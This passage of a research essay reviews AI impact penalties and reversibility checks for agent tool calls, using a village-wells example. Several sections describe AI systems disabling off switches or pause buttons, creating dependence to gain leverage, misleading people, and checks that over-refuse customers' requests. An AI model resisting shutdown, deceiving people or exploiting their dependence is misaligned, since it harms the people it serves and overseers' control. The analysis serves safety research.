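To make the penalty practical, Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing it over a set of representative states. The AI could find these by learning policies that end in distinct states, as an earlier method for estimating empowerment does. The formula would stay the same, but the choice of representatives would determine which losses count. Suppose the AI breaks the village's three wells, which nobody can repair, in the usual order.

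| Representative states | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| all wells working; none working | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| only the far well working; none working | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

If the list includes "all wells working", the AI could break the last two wells without penalty. If it includes "only the far well working" instead, the last well has some protection, but only if the AI breaks the far well last. An AI that broke the far well first would incur the whole penalty at once and could then break the other two without further penalty.

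The 2020 successor, which rewards the AI for keeping future tasks achievable, uses a small neural network to estimate how easily the AI could get from one state to another. One half of the network condenses the starting state into five numbers, the other half does the same for the goal, and the network compares the two lists to produce the estimate. Krakovna and colleagues trained it on goals drawn from a store of 100 states the AI had already visited. Each time the AI visited a state outside the store, that state had a 1% chance of replacing a stored one, so a rare state needed about a hundred visits, on average, to get in.

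The distinctions the network makes therefore depend on where the AI has been and on which differences five numbers can represent. If the network gives a village with one working well and a village with none the same five numbers, the effect is the same as if the state description did not distinguish them.

Krakovna and colleagues also found a way to choose $\beta$ without a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences. They took the highest value at which the AI still earned its full task reward, or at least 90% of it when they used the network. This works if the side effect is only a shortcut. But in the village, the AI earns its full reward only by destroying the wells, because a village without wells orders four times as much water. The rule would therefore select a $\beta$ low enough to let the AI destroy them. Since breaking all three wells gains 900 points and has a total penalty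 of 7/8, that $\beta$ would be below about 1,030.

### One number for a whole world

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley turned Conway's Game of Life into a test for side effects. In the original game, the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. In SafeLife, an AI walks around the grid and earns points for building or removing certain patterns. No cell next to the AI can come to life or die, so the AI can disturb a pattern just by walking past. Wainwright and Eckersley thought AUP, which penalises changes in how well the AI could pursue other goals, needed further research before anyone could use it in large, changing worlds.

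*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife. Earlier tests had used many random goals in worlds with dozens of states. SafeLife has billions of states, and learning how well the AI could pursue even one random goal there would take an enormous amount of experience. So they used a single goal, produced by a neural network.

The AI first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the system collected pictures of the game screen. A network learned to compress each picture into one number and redraw the picture from it, and that number became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the AI learned how much auxiliary reward each action would let it collect. In the final 3.9 million steps it learned the actual task, with a penalty whenever an action changed how much auxiliary reward it could expect to collect, compared with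 doing nothing. Turner and colleagues raised the penalty's weight gradually so that the AI would learn the task first, rather than learn to stand still to avoid the penalty.

The task reward ignored green cells. Turner and colleagues scored side effects by measuring how far the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode differed from what it would have been without the AI. The table compares the results with those of an AI trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

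| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| build patterns, nothing else changing | slightly higher | 28% |
| remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| build patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% |
| build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

These were good results for 2020, since the penalty contained no information about green cells, but they were uneven. When Turner and colleagues repeated the first task on new sets of levels, just over half of the side effects remained under the same settings, and performance varied considerably between sets. They tested each AI on the levels it had trained on. Using more than two auxiliary goals gave poor results, although extra goals had helped in the gridworlds, and the researchers could not explain why.

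A cruder penalty, which counted cells that differed from the starting state, did better on side effects in two of the three tasks where nothing changed by itself. When yellow cells appeared at random, the AI with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

What the single number represented depended on what the AI happened to see while moving at random and on what helped the network redraw those images, since nobody chose it in advance. Turner and colleagues suspect that one number was enough because destroying a pattern makes many goals harder at once, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. That may be true in a grid full of fragile patterns, but it is less likely in a village, where a padlock on a well changes a few pixels and hardly affects the ability of an AI with the key to achieve its goals.

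Later work moved away from penalties of this kind. Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, recast the problem as a game in which a person tells the AI its true objective only after it has begun to act. The AI does best by preparing for a range of plausible objectives, so that range determines which losses matter. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced AUP's learned estimates with scores from any available evaluator, such as a smaller language model, so the distinctions between losses depend on the evaluator.

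### Can anyone undo this call?

A language-model agent edits files or places orders through separate calls to software tools. Designers can check a call before it runs without computing what every state of the world would allow. Several papers from 2026 therefore describe checks on whether anyone could undo the call afterwards. These checks all rely on labels that people attach to the tools in advance.

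Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort calls into five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | changes nothing | act |
| R1 | the agent can restore the earlier state exactly | act, then notify |
| R2 | a further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost | ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3 | recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time |
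| R4 | nobody can recall or make up for the effect | never act alone |

Exact restoration requires that somebody recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent can write it back without help, and that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. The software checks each call against a registry of 536 tools and treats unknown calls as R4. If a tool's purpose is to send content to outsiders, the call is R4 even if the agent can delete the message later. But if an outsider only receives a notice of some other change, the class depends on whether the agent can reverse that change.

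The software applied its own rules correctly in all 738 checks, which shows only that it is consistent. The labels are less reliable, since Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance and agreed with 75 of the 148 labels rated. Of the 31 tools that the registry lists as restorable, Sufi moved 30 to a higher class. In recordings of earlier agent runs, the software would have paused all 29 harmful calls that Waghmare and Sufi could trace. A rule that pauses at every change to data would have paused 18. The software caught the other 11 because it treats visits to web pages as possible leaks.

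The recovery tests bear more directly on lost alternatives. An agent edited a file, a colleague edited it afterwards, and the experimenters then restored the agent's saved copy. The file matched its original state exactly, but the colleague's work was gone in all eight cases. Deleting a database table that an agent had created also erased a row somebody else had since added. A safer procedure restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit.

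Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, search for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed one. A human curator writes down which tools undo which others and how confident to be in each link. If an undo restores the position only at some cost, its score is

$$\phi = w\,(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$$

where $w$ is the curator's confidence and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1. Booking a flight again after cancelling it is an undo of this sort, because the new reservation has a different number. Using up an irreplaceable resource scores 0, and so does any effect outside the system, such as an outgoing message. A sequence scores as low as its weakest step, and the software refuses calls that score below 0.80. It compares the proposed call with the current database and the calls already made, but it doesn't run the undo to see whether it works.

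Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service with six models in three industries. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. It rose for four models in the airline tasks and fell for five in retail, where the software often refused returns and exchanges that customers may have wanted. The task score does not measure harm prevented. In one airline comparison, a version that recognised only exact undos, and so refused almost every change, raised the score by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080. The experiments therefore give no evidence that searching for an undo works better than refusing nearly everything.

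*Small agents should know what their tools do* classifies tools by effect as pure calculation, reading, writing or destructive. A call is destructive if it removes data, reaches other people or moves money. Sending an email therefore counts as destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. The agent must propose a destructive call and wait for the user to confirm it. A program then replays the agent's calls, checks them against the tools' labels and reports any destructive call that the user had not confirmed.

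Training on such tasks raised one small model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in a shop with unfamiliar tools. But the model relied mainly on the tools' names to decide when to ask for confirmation, and it asked much less often when the names were new. Adding the effect labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little.

### The cancelled tanker

Suppose all three wells have failed, and the village council pays a tanker company to keep one lorry free in case the AI's deliveries stop. As before, delivered water is worth 10 to a household. Water from the tanker is worth 7 after subtracting its price, so dependence on the AI is 3. The AI also handles the council's paperwork. It sees a monthly charge for a lorry that nobody has used and cancels the contract. That afternoon, the company hires the lorry out to a building site for two years.

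The next morning a clerk notices and restores the database entry. The contract is active again, with the right dates and price, but there is no lorry. The household's dependence on the AI is now 10. If the state description included only the council's database, undiscounted relative reachability would assign no penalty, because the AI could have restored the entry itself.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the cancellation fails the third condition for exact restoration because an outside party has acted on it. But the software assigns the class before the call, when the lorry is still free, so whoever labels the tool has to foresee what the company might do. R3 seems the best fit because getting the lorry back requires the company's agreement. A less careful labeller could treat the company's notice as incidental, look only at the database entry and choose R1. The AI would then tell the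 council only after cancelling.

The safer procedure from the file tests would not help the clerk. It works in those tests because the colleague's edit is visible in the file. The company's decision is not recorded in the council's system, so a check for later changes would find none and allow the restoration.

Under POLAR, the result depends on how the curator classifies the cancellation. If the curator lists it as an effect outside the system, it scores 0 and the software blocks it. If the curator lists signing again as the way to undo it, with a confidence of 0.95 and a cost of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the call goes through. To block the call, the curator would have to set the cost above about 0.16. Checking the database wouldn't correct the mistake unless the database recorded how many lorries the company had left.

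*Small agents should know what their tools do* lists cancelling an order as destructive, and cancelling a contract is much the same, so the AI would have to ask first. But if the council's software has only a general tool for editing contracts, a designer might label that tool as writing, like changing a delivery address. The AI would then only have to read the contract before cancelling it.

| Scheme | Label that marks the loss | Label that misses it |
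|---|---|---|
| Waghmare and Sufi | hard to recover, or irreversible | restorable |
| Kang and colleagues | effect outside the system | undone by signing again, at a small cost |
| *Small agents should know what their tools do* | destructive | writing |

### Asking more of the checks than their designers did

The designers built these schemes to prevent irreversible errors, such as deleting records or spending money without permission. By that standard, pausing before the cancellation is a success, even if the only recorded reason is that the company would receive a message. Preserving people's alternatives is a separate goal, so not every gap below should count as a defect.

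The labels mark a call as hard to reverse, but they don't measure what people lose by it. If the council had five tanker contracts, cancelling one would get the same label as cancelling the last. A designer could add a rule for this case, since Waghmare and Sufi let an operator raise a tool's class for a stated reason, and POLAR can make some undos depend on the current state of the database. But the designer would have to know in advance that the contracts were substitutes for one another and for the AI's deliveries.

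The checks also apply to actions that add an alternative. Signing a contract with a second tanker company sends a message outside the system and commits money. *Small agents should know what their tools do* would require the AI to get confirmation before signing, as it would before the cancellation. POLAR would block the signing outright if the curator had listed the message as an outside effect.

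Asking for confirmation protects the villagers only if the AI asks the right person. The council would probably refuse to cancel its only backup if it were told what the contract was for. But if the company that runs the AI also manages the village's contracts, the request goes to the company. The company has no more reason to protect the backup than it had to order a locked well reopened.

Finally, all three schemes check calls, but an AI can lose the contract without making one. If the contract ends unless somebody renews it by the first of the month, the AI only has to let the date pass.

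## Does penalising changes in the AI's own abilities protect people's alternatives?

Penalising changes in the AI's own abilities protects people's alternatives only when people's loss of them also changes what the AI can do. Sometimes the AI loses an ability too. If a well collapses for good, for example, the AI can't draw water from it either. The AI can also gain an ability, because people without alternatives will agree to things they would otherwise refuse. A penalty that counts gains can register this, but it also discourages the AI from restoring an alternative.

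### Goals in place of states

AUP starts from a list of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. The AI never pursues these goals, which serve only as gauges of what it could do. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the largest discounted total the AI could collect under goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. In Turner's dissertation, which includes the 2019 paper that introduced AUP, the AI's reward becomes

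$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $R$ is the task reward, $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$ did earlier. Dividing by the denominator gives the change as a share of everything the AI could have achieved after idling for one step, so an action that ended all its abilities would have a share of 1. In Turner's gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, so the AI never finished its task when $\lambda$ was above 1. He drew 30 auxiliary goals at random for most tests and found that five were enough.

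Relative reachability, which uses one goal per state and counts only losses, is close to a special case of this approach. Krakovna and colleagues set each goal's reward to 1 for reaching its state and 0 otherwise, and the two methods match only if the AI can receive each reward no more than once per episode.

A penalty can measure the AI's ability to reach states or to achieve goals. In either case, it can be truncated, counting only losses of ability, or absolute, counting gains as well. The choice between truncated and absolute may matter more than the choice between states and goals. Turner expected relative reachability to pass all five of his tests if it used the stepwise baseline and absolute differences, and he credited AUP's better results to those design choices.

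### Turner's argument

Random goals contain no information about villagers or wells, so it isn't obvious why preserving the AI's ability to pursue them should help anyone else. Turner gave his reasons in a sequence of posts written under the name TurnTrout. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want.
2. How much the world has physically changed is therefore the wrong thing to measure.
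3. Catastrophes caused by AI come mainly from AIs that seek power.
4. An AI that does not gain power will therefore leave people's abilities intact, even if it knows nothing about them.

In the discussion of *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner and a reader consider a taxi driver who hears where the next passenger is going. The driver's plans change, but Turner says that if all destinations suit the driver equally, the driver has only learned a fact. Turner also complained that earlier writing on impact, including a post on relative reachability, described disruption of the environment when the real concern was that people should stay able to get what they want.

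*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) argues against measuring the world directly. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the world enormously but wouldn't matter to us. A reader, Kaj Sotala, added that moving a pile of money from the moon to Alpha Centauri makes no difference to someone who can't reach either. The village example shows the opposite, since a padlock is a tiny physical change that can cut a household off from its only well.

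The claim about power comes from *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020). According to the conjecture, the best plan for a goal that conflicts with ours tends to be catastrophic, because gaining power helps an AI achieve that goal. A catastrophe here is an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. The conjecture rests on the claims that people who still control the future can usually make something good of it, and that an AI normally has a reason to take that control only if it wants power for a goal of its own. Turner allows exceptions, such as an AI that sets off a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid.

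The argument covers the AI that breaks wells to sell more water, but not the delivery cart that crushes a well by accident. Joe Collman found the same gap in the wording of the conjecture. He wrote that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of a lack of oxygen, but it doesn't follow that they would live if they had oxygen. Turner's conclusion needs the stronger claim that when an AI's best plan is catastrophic, power-seeking is always the reason. Collman thought Turner meant this, with an exception for simply malicious goals, and asked him to say so.

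The evidence for the conjecture is also open to dispute. Turner later proved theorems showing that, in a range of simple models, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown is the best way to achieve most goals. The title of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, indicates that he doubts how much such results establish about the danger from real systems.

Even the definition of impact is a problem for the villagers. A reader suggested that a friendly, powerful AI would count as a catastrophe because it would take control from people. TurnTrout replied that an AI that helps you get what you want does not destroy your ability to get it. By that standard, a village with no wells and a reliable AI may have lost very little. Pratto's measure of power had the same problem with reliable suppliers.

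### The AI's abilities as a stand-in for people's

One critic in the discussion of the sequence accepted Turner's definition of impact but asked why his conclusion followed from it. If impact on a person is a change in that person's ability to pursue their goals, the penalty should apply to that change. AUP instead penalises changes in the AI's ability to pursue goals assigned to the AI. We want a penalty because the AI's goals are not ours, so why should keeping the AI's ability steady also keep ours steady?

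Turner and the critic were discussing a version of AUP in which the auxiliary goal is the AI's own task. The critic thought that keeping the AI's overall power low would probably work, but doubted that the penalty would keep it low without being heavy enough to stop the AI from acting at all. Turner compared this version to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading any machines. The critic asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or switch to better steel. Turner agreed that these were good questions and left them for later.

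Another reader worried that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to measure its impact on people. TurnTrout answered that the theory describes why people find things important, and that a safe design doesn't have to calculate this directly. Matthew Barnett added that a slightly wrong auxiliary goal may do little harm, while a slightly wrong task goal could be catastrophic.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the main objection in a 2021 interview with Turner. He asked why AUP measures what the robot can do, when a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer put it on the table. Turner said that convenience was a large part of the reason, because a designer knows which actions the robot has, while a person's possible actions are hard to list. He also argued that if people can still correct the AI, and the AI can still do the right thing, there is a limit to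 how much people can lose. He accepted that the AI's ability is an imperfect measure of ours, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner, and he agreed that AUP is useful only if people can correct the AI.

That is the same defence as for the locked well. It works if someone who acts for the villagers can order the AI to unlock the well. Without such a person, drawing more random goals doesn't help much, because AUP considers only how well the AI itself could pursue each goal. An AI with the key can pursue almost any goal involving the well about as easily after locking it as before, while a villager can't pursue any of them.

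Turner had become less hopeful by the time of the interview. He expected that even with a correct measure of impact, competing firms would keep allowing their AIs to have a little more impact.

### The canal

Emerson's account of dependence suggests another way a penalty could register the loss of the well. If the villagers need the AI more, it can overcome more of their resistance and so bring about things it couldn't before. A truncated penalty doesn't count this change because it is a gain for the AI.

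Suppose the company that runs the AI wants a canal across the village's fields. The villagers refuse to dig it while they have a well, but without one they would dig it in exchange for water. An illustrative model has four states, since the well works or is broken and the canal exists or doesn't. Breaking the well takes one step. Getting the canal dug takes another, and is possible only while the well is broken. The table gives the reachability of each state at $\gamma_r = 0.9$, first from the baseline and then from the state just after the AI breaks the well.

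| State to reach | Well beyond repair | AI can repair the well in one step |
|---|---|---|
| well works, no canal | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0.9 |
| well broken, no canal | 0.9 → 1 | 0.9 → 1 |
| well broken, canal dug | 0.81 → 0.9 | 0.81 → 0.9 |
| well works, canal dug | 0 → 0 | 0.729 → 0.81 |
| **Truncated penalty** | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| **Absolute penalty** | 0.2975 | 0.09275 |

If nobody can repair the well, most of the penalty comes from losing the working well, and counting gains adds only 0.0475. If the AI can repair it, the truncated penalty, which counts only losses, is a tenth as large. The absolute penalty, which also counts gains, is then almost four times the truncated one. So counting gains helps most where relative reachability was weakest.

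The canal states become easier to reach whether or not the AI asks for a canal, which fits Emerson's idea of power as a potential. But 0.025 of the gain in each column doesn't reflect dependence. It arises only because states with a broken well are easier to reach once the well is broken, and breaking an ornament would have the same kind of effect.

Counting gains makes a bigger difference the more the villagers would concede. Suppose the well can't be repaired once broken, and there are five projects like the canal, each of which the villagers would carry out in one step if they had no well. The model then has 64 states. The truncated penalty for breaking the well falls to 1/64 (about 0.016), because the working well now accounts for only one of those states. The absolute penalty, which also counts gains, is about 0.054.

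But these gains depend heavily on discounting. Without it, the absolute penalty in the original example equals the truncated one, at 0.25 if the well is beyond repair and 0 if the AI can repair it. The AI could already get the canal from the baseline by breaking the well first, so all it gains by having broken the well is a head start. In general, if the AI can be certain of getting from the baseline $b$ to the current state $c$ in $k$ steps, then for every state $s$

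$$R(c;s) - R(b;s) \le 1 - \gamma_r^{\,k}$$

At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a one-step action can therefore increase the reachability of any state by at most 0.01, however much the villagers would then concede. By this measure, at least, an AI that can take away people's alternatives at any time already has most of the power it would gain by doing so.

### A goal that follows the price of water

AUP can do better here than a sum over states if someone chooses the right auxiliary goal. Suppose the goal's daily reward is the most a household would pay for that day's delivered water. If delivered water is worth 10 to the household and well water is worth 9, it would pay at most 1, but without a usable well it would pay up to 10.

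If the AI locks the only well today, it could collect 10 a day under this goal from now on. If it does nothing today, it could collect 1 today and lock the well tomorrow. The difference of 9 equals the rise in the household's dependence. The difference is also 9 if the AI breaks the well, whether or not anyone can repair it. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, relative reachability gave these three losses penalties ranging from 0.5 to 0.005, although each household lost the same amount.

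This works only if the penalty counts gains. A truncated penalty on the same goal would be zero for locking the well and 9 for opening it again, because opening it reduces what the AI could charge. (All these figures are before AUP's scaling.)

A designer who writes down this goal has already realised that the villagers might come to depend on the AI. A randomly drawn goal is unlikely to involve what a household would pay, so AUP loses its main attraction, which is that nobody has to know what matters. The AI must also predict how people would respond to prices it may never charge. With the stepwise baseline, it still incurs the penalty only once.

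### Disabling the off switch

The clearest experimental case of an AI gaining from a human loss involves an off switch. In a gridworld from Turner's work, the AI's episode ends unless it disables the switch within two steps. It cannot reach its goal in that time, so it can finish the task only by disabling the switch. The desired behaviour is to let the shutdown happen and leave the task unfinished.

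Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties that used an inaction baseline, in which the AI shuts down on schedule. The AI disabled its off switch under truncated penalties, which count only lost abilities, but not under absolute penalties, which also count the abilities it gains by staying on. They found this with both relative reachability and a measure based on AUP.

One can read this as a test of a human option, since people who can switch a machine off have an alternative to putting up with it. The penalty's formula does not include those people, but it counts their loss indirectly, as a gain in the AI's abilities, as it did with the canal.

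Unlike the canal, the off switch registers even without discounting, because an AI that has shut down can't disable the switch the next day. The same would be true of a well that the AI had only one chance to break. Suppose the council will fit a steel cover tomorrow that the AI can't get through, and the well can't be repaired once broken. Adding a state for the covered well brings the total to five. If the AI breaks the well today, it can no longer reach the covered-well state, but it can reach two states that it couldn't have reached from the baseline, the broken well with a canal and the broken well without one. Without discounting, the truncated penalty is 1/5 and the absolute penalty is 3/5.

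The AI also has to look far enough ahead for the penalty to register the gain. Turner gives the example of an auxiliary goal with a reward of 1 for every step the AI stays on. If the penalty compares disabling the switch with being idle for a single step, the difference is only 1, because the idle AI could still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing it with shutdown gives a difference of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that he used. An AUP agent that made only the one-step comparison disabled the switch, while one that compared predictions several steps ahead left it alone, unless its penalty counted only losses.

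Predicting further ahead would not help in the same way with an ordinary well. The AI could still break the well on the tenth day after nine idle days, so the gain would again be only a head start.

These results are thin evidence about human options because they come from one toy world, with a timer in place of a person. Krakovna and colleagues note that their result does not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted AI gets stuck instead of its episode ending. The two research groups also got different results with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that the AI left the switch on under every penalty with that baseline, while Turner found that the AI disabled it under the starting-state version of AUP at ordinary values of $\lambda$.

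In the experiment, shutdown was also certain unless the AI prevented it, whereas real off switches are mostly held in reserve. If people would use theirs in only one case in a hundred, the AI's expected gain from disabling it is about a hundredth as large. The penalty might then register the disabled switch as physical damage, as it would a broken vase, but not if the AI could reconnect the switch at any time. People also rarely use a spare well, so the gain from destroying it may be just as hard to detect.

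### Giving an alternative back

Recent work still uses absolute differences. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, they help avoid giving the AI an incentive to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

An absolute penalty, however, is the same for restoring the villagers' alternative as for taking it away, because it doesn't change if the current state and the baseline trade places. In the canal example with a repairable well, the penalty is 0.09275 whether the AI breaks the well or repairs it after a storm breaks it. A truncated penalty differs between the two, but in the wrong direction. It is 0.025 for breaking the well and 0.06775 for repairing it, because a working well puts the canal further out of the AI's reach.

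Krakovna and colleagues warn that absolute penalties can interfere with desirable changes more than truncated ones do. In their conveyor-belt experiment, undiscounted relative reachability had avoided offsetting, but when they switched to absolute differences with the inaction baseline, the AI put the rescued vase back on the belt to break, because an intact vase let it reach more states than it could have in the baseline.

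A designer could mix the rules, penalising only losses of ability for goals about the state of the village and only gains for the price goal. Under the price goal, locking the well would then incur a penalty of 9, and opening it would incur none. For every other goal on the list, someone would have to judge whether the AI's gains come at the villagers' expense. Most villagers would welcome some gains, such as the AI learning to repair wells.

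## Can a penalty measure people's alternatives directly?

A penalty can measure people's alternatives directly if it compares what people could do for themselves, with the AI inactive, before and after the AI acts. Researchers have designed rewards that include other people's prospects or count the goals people can attain. But these rewards usually include the AI's help in what people can do, so an AI could replace every well with a tap it controls and the measure might not change. Leaving out the AI's help solves that problem, but someone then has to model people's abilities, decide whom to count and allow for dependence that people choose.

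### Adding other people's prospects to the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues put other people's prospects into the AI's reward. They describe these prospects with value functions. A value function $V$ gives, for each state, the total reward somebody can expect from there on. The AI may not know who will use the place after it or what they will want, so it works with several possible value functions and a probability $P(V)$ for each. When it finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

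$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

The weight $\alpha_2$ sets how much other people's prospects matter, and a weight $\alpha_1$ does the same for the AI's own task.

In the factory with one key, the second worker scored −123, including a penalty of 100 for never making a box. When $\alpha_2$ was above 1, the AI let the second worker use the key first, and the AI scored −33 and the worker −25. These scores were swapped when the AI used the key first and returned it.

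In another version, the second worker arrived only after the AI had left. When the weight was high enough, the AI carried spare materials to the factory for the newcomer, who could have fetched them with no more effort. The AI was then doing favours, which goes beyond avoiding side effects.

A losses-only version replaces $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so the AI gains nothing by leaving people better off than they were at the start. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a doll that several agents want to play with in turn. The AI leaves the doll closer to most of them under the original reward, but under the losses-only version it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one agent walk further.

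This comes close to what the village needs. If the AI locks the wells and leaves, the households have poor prospects in the final state, and the AI's reward falls even though the AI could have opened the locks. But the reward includes people's prospects only when the AI finishes, and an AI that delivers water every day never finishes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can give an AI a reason to avoid finishing.

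Their formula for people and AI acting at the same time removes the wait by adding the other people's rewards at every step. However, a household that drinks delivered water then gets a high reward whether or not it has a well.

### Counting the goals people can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that tries to increase human power, by which they mean people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The AI does not need to know which goals people actually have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from a list of explicit requirements. The 2026 version has four steps:

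1. For each person $h$ and possible goal $g$, the AI estimates a capability $C_h^g$. This is the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay, given how the AI expects that person, everybody else and itself to behave.
2. It combines the goals into the person's power, measured in bits: $I_h = \log_2 \sum_g (C_h^g)^\zeta$.
3. It combines the people: $P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$.
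4. It combines present and future into long-term power, which is lower when power is uneven over time or uncertain.

The AI then favours actions that lead to more long-term power, but does not always take the highest-scoring one, in case the measure leaves something out.

The exponent $\zeta$ is above 1, which makes reliable choices count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. If the choice is instead between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, the person can attain each outcome with probability 1/2. With $\zeta = 2$, the sum is $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$, which gives 0 bits.

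The parameter $\xi$ protects people who have little power. At $\xi = 1$, no gain to one other person with a single either-or choice can make up for taking away somebody's last such choice, but large enough gains to two other people can.

The logarithm also accounts for the loss of the last well better than relative reachability does. Suppose the AI delivers nothing, and each evening a household can either fetch water from any working well or do without. With three wells, the household has four choices it can be certain of carrying out, or 2 bits.

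| Well broken | Certain choices | Fall in power (bits) | Relative reachability penalty | Rise in dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | 4 → 3 | 0.42 | 1/2 | 1 |
| middle | 3 → 2 | 0.58 | 1/4 | 2 |
| far | 2 → 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 6 |

Each well lost reduces power more than the one before, because losing a choice matters more to somebody who has few. But the measure counts choices regardless of how good they are. Breaking the far well first would also reduce power by 0.42 bits, although the household's dependence would not change.

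### Side effects of empowering people

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small gridworld where a locked door kept a simulated person from part of the grid. The AI treated every open square as a possible goal for that person. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the measure can lead to useful help even when the AI doesn't know what the person wants. The test did not include an alternative that the AI could gain from destroying.

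Both papers describe side effects, one of which is that the AI may gain more power than the people it helps. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 example, the AI opens boxes of switches, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The AI hands over the readable ones and keeps the rest, because passing on switches that nobody can use would only delay opening the next box.

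In another of their examples, the AI may also mislead two people about each other. Each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one cooperates, that person's chance is 1/3 and the other's is 1. If both defect, each has a chance of 1/6. Someone who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, so the AI can get both to cooperate by making each falsely believe that the other will defect.

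The side effect that matters most for the village concerns shutdown. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI in 2026 that can disable its own pause button. Let $y$ be a person's power with the AI's help and $x$ their power without it, and suppose the AI expects the person to pause it with probability $p$ at each opportunity. When $x$ and $y$ are both large, the AI does better by leaving the pause button working than by disabling it only if

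$$p\,\gamma_r\,(y - x) < 1$$

where $\gamma_r$ is the AI's discount factor. At $p = 0.1$ and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, it disables the button once the gap exceeds about 10.

The gap $y - x$ resembles Blau's measure of dependence, since it compares having the supplier with not having it. The more people depend on the AI, the more reason it has to stop them from pausing it. Once it has disabled the pause button, it no longer expects people to have to manage without it, so their wells add little to its estimate of their power. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power by this measure, but this defence depends on how good the measure is.

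### Wells replaced by taps

Suppose the AI caps all three wells and installs a tap beside each one, fed from the AI's own source. The water is as good, the walk is the same, and the AI intends to keep the taps running. The household still has four certain choices, so it still has 2 bits of power. But if the AI ever shuts the taps, the household has no water.

Listing wells and taps as separate goals would not help. The household would lose three goals and gain three, and under one requirement in the 2026 paper, power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Krakovna and colleagues showed the same weakness in empowerment with their example of the sushi and the vase. The taps, however, are just as useful to the household as the wells were, and differ in who can take them away.

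Emerson's definition of dependence captures this change, because water from the taps is not available outside the relation with the supplier. A measure of people's reach that includes the taps has the same weakness as Pratto's account of power.

A binding commitment could make the swap acceptable. In the 2025 paper, the AI predicts people's behaviour as if they expected it to take the worst action it has not ruled out, so it has a reason to make commitments. If it permanently hands the valves and the water source over to the village, the taps belong to the villagers as much as the wells did, but if the AI or its operator can withdraw the promise, the villagers remain dependent.

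Heitzig and Potham also suggest a direct remedy in appendices to both papers. They would add to the AI's model a chance, above $1-\gamma_r$ per step, that the AI breaks down and does nothing from then on. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a chance of just over 1% per step would put about half of the discounted future after the breakdown, by a simple calculation. Capping the wells would lower the household's power in that half, so the AI would have a reason to leave them open. The 2025 paper lists this as a possible extension of the model, and its experiment did not include it.

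### What a person could secure alone

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an AI that can only give advice. In the model, a person follows the advice a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The AI's messages can increase $\varepsilon$, so the person may gradually stop ignoring the advice even though they are always free to ignore it.

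Oberman sets four requirements for a measure of power in this setting. It must not depend on assumptions about which goals are likely. It must track the ability to make outcomes different, rather than how good the available outcomes are. It must be zero when the AI's messages have no effect and, when the person always complies, match the power of an AI acting directly. It must let a loss be calculated by subtraction. Oberman argues that empowerment fails the last requirement, and that a measure of Turner's that averages over possible reward functions fails the first two.

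For a person with utility function $u$ in state $x$, Oberman defines power as the value the person can guarantee whatever the AI says:

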